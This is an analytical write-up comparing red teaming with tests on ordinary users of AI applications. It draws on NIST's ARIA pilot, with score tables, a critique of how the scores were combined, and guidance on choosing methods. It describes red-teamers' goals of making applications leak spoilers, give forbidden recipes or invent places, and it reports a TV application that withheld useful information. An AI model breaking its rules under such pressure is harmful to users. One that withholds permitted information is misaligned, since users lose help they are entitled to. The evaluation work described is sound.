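The most direct comparison comes from a 2024 pilot by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that develops measurements and technical standards. The pilot, part of NIST's Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme, tested the same applications in three ways. Five organisations submitted seven applications, according to Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. The public exercise with 457 people was part of this effort.

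NIST tested each application in three ways. In model testing, it sent the application a fixed list of three to eight prompts, depending on the task. In red teaming, people tried to make the application break its rules. In field testing, people used it for its normal purpose. The published instructions for red teaming and field testing were very different (NIST, 2025).

| Task | What it stands in for | Red teamers' goal | Field testers' goal |
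|---|---|---|---|
| TV Spoilers | Leaks of private or dangerous information | Get spoilers, or make the application withhold harmless facts | Learn about a series without spoilers |
| Meal Planner | Failures to adapt to the user, such as harmful bias | Get a recipe with a forbidden ingredient, or make the application withhold food advice | Plan a meal that suits their own diet |
| Pathfinder | False statements made with confidence | Get invented places or impossible routes | Plan a trip they might take |

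Afterwards the red teamers reported how many attacks they had tried and how many had worked. Field testers rated how helpful, accurate and complete the information was, and how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip. Trained annotators also read 508 conversations across the whole pilot, looking for broken rules and other faults.

In *Branching Out*, Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025) analysed one application for each task, using questionnaires from 51 red teamers and 19 field testers and annotations of 196 sessions. They converted everything to a scale from 0 to 10, where a higher score means a greater risk that the application does not do its job properly. The overall score is the highest of the three scores.

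| Method | Travel application | TV application | Meal application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

Each method gave the highest score for one application. These scores are weak evidence that each method found problems the other two missed and that a developer needs all three, though both may be true.

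The result for the TV application depends on which average is used. The researchers combined the field testers' answers to five questions using the median, the middle value, but used the mean for red teamers. The five field scores were 5.00, 5.00, 5.00, 1.67 and 0, which have a median of 5.00 and a mean of 3.33. Using the mean would lower the application's field-testing score from 4.29 to about 3.46, just below its red-teaming score.

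The 6.30 for the meal application comes from a small sample of scripted conversations. Some of the scripted prompts began with phrases like "Actually, this is what I meant", which would confuse an application that received them one at a time. Greenberg and colleagues allow for that possibility, and also suggest that the prompts may not reflect how people plan meals, or that field testers missed faults that the annotators noticed. For the travel application, the gap between red teaming and field testing is small, and the pilot gave no margins of error.

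The annotators' scores for broken rules are more informative, because they measured the same thing under both methods.

| Broken rules, as scored by annotators | Travel application | TV application | Meal application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | 3.87 | 5.40 | 4.24 |
| Field testing | 3.42 | 3.26 | 2.50 |

As expected, red teamers got more rule-breaking out of all three applications than field testers did. But the field testers' scores were well above zero, so people only trying to plan a meal or a trip also ran into broken rules. For the travel application, the field testers' scores were nearly as high as the red teamers'.

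The results for the TV application are the best hint that the methods found different problems. Red teamers got it to break its rules more than they did the other two applications. The typical field tester strongly disagreed that it had revealed any spoilers, but rated it only in the middle of the scale for helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction. Field testers' main complaint seems to have been that it wasn't very useful. A red team looking for leaks could easily praise an application for withholding information that its users need.

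The field testers' answers are inconclusive. NIST counted both giving forbidden information and withholding permitted information as breaking a rule. The annotators may have marked the TV application down for saying too little, or they may have seen spoilers that users did not recognise. Users of the travel application had a similar difficulty, since they could not tell from the chat alone whether an unfamiliar museum existed. In an uncalibrated set of judgements, the annotators also could not determine whether a rule had been broken in 111 of 741 cases (15%).

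The scores for irrelevant or superfluous information also look odd. The three applications scored 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42 in field testing, and exactly 4.69 each in red teaming. Three unrelated products are unlikely to score so similarly. The way the researchers scored or combined the annotations probably explains it, so I would put little weight on that result.

A better comparison would list every distinct failure and record who found it. Suppose red teamers found 40 failures and field testers found 20. If 18 were on both lists, field testing would have added only two. If five were on both, it would have added 15, and a developer who skipped it would have missed more than a quarter of the 55 known failures. The pilot's scores are consistent with either case. The pilot also used mild harms such as spoilers, so it did not fairly test red teaming's greatest strength, finding rare and severe harms.

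NIST hopes that large-scale field testing will show how often, and for whom, an application does good or harm, but the programme had 19 field testers, too few to show this. *Reality Check* (2025) describes tests with thousands of people, whose varied prompts would be hard for a developer to anticipate and therefore to train for. In September 2026 NIST published a manual for planning more evaluations of this type.

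### Choosing between the two approaches

To choose between red teaming and tests on ordinary users, a developer can start by asking whether a harm requires a user who intends it. Users get a recipe for poison only by seeking one, so testing ordinary users would add little. False reassurance about a headache requires only a user who leaves something out and believes the reply, so a developer should watch people describe their symptoms. Some harms, such as an agent deleting a company's records, can happen with or without intent, so it makes sense to use both methods.

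A clean result also means something different for each method. If a red team fails to break a system, the developer has learned that these testers could not do it with the instructions and time they had. This is some evidence that the system can resist attackers of similar skill, but almost no evidence about whether users will rely on it too much. If 15 ordinary users come to no harm, common problems with the tested tasks are unlikely, but a determined attacker might still break the system quickly.

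An automated red team can also repeat thousands of attempts after every update for little more than the price of computing, while each round of tests with people requires recruiting, paying and observing participants.

| | Red teaming | Tests with ordinary users |
|---|---|---|
| Starting assumption | Someone wants the system to do harm and will keep trying | The user wants help, but may leave things out, misread the reply or trust it too much |
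| Participants | Security specialists, subject experts, crowdworkers or attacking programs | People like the real users, with at least 15 from each distinct group in a final test |
| What counts as a finding | A reply or action that the organisers defined as harmful | A use error, a close call or a bad decision, even if the reply broke no rule |
| Harms found well | Dangerous instructions, leaked secrets, hijacked agents and other severe harms that are rare in normal use | Omitted symptoms, misunderstood advice, overreliance and vague instructions to agents |
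| Harms missed | Harmless-looking replies that mislead people, and anything the instructions left out | Attacks, rare failures, and slow harms that outlast the test |
| Cost | Low per attempt when automated; higher with skilled people, who may also find the material distressing | Recruitment, payment and observers' time, again after each major change |
| Decision it can support | Whether the safeguards can withstand attackers of a given skill, and which to strengthen first | Whether people can use the assistant safely for the tested tasks, and what to redesign |
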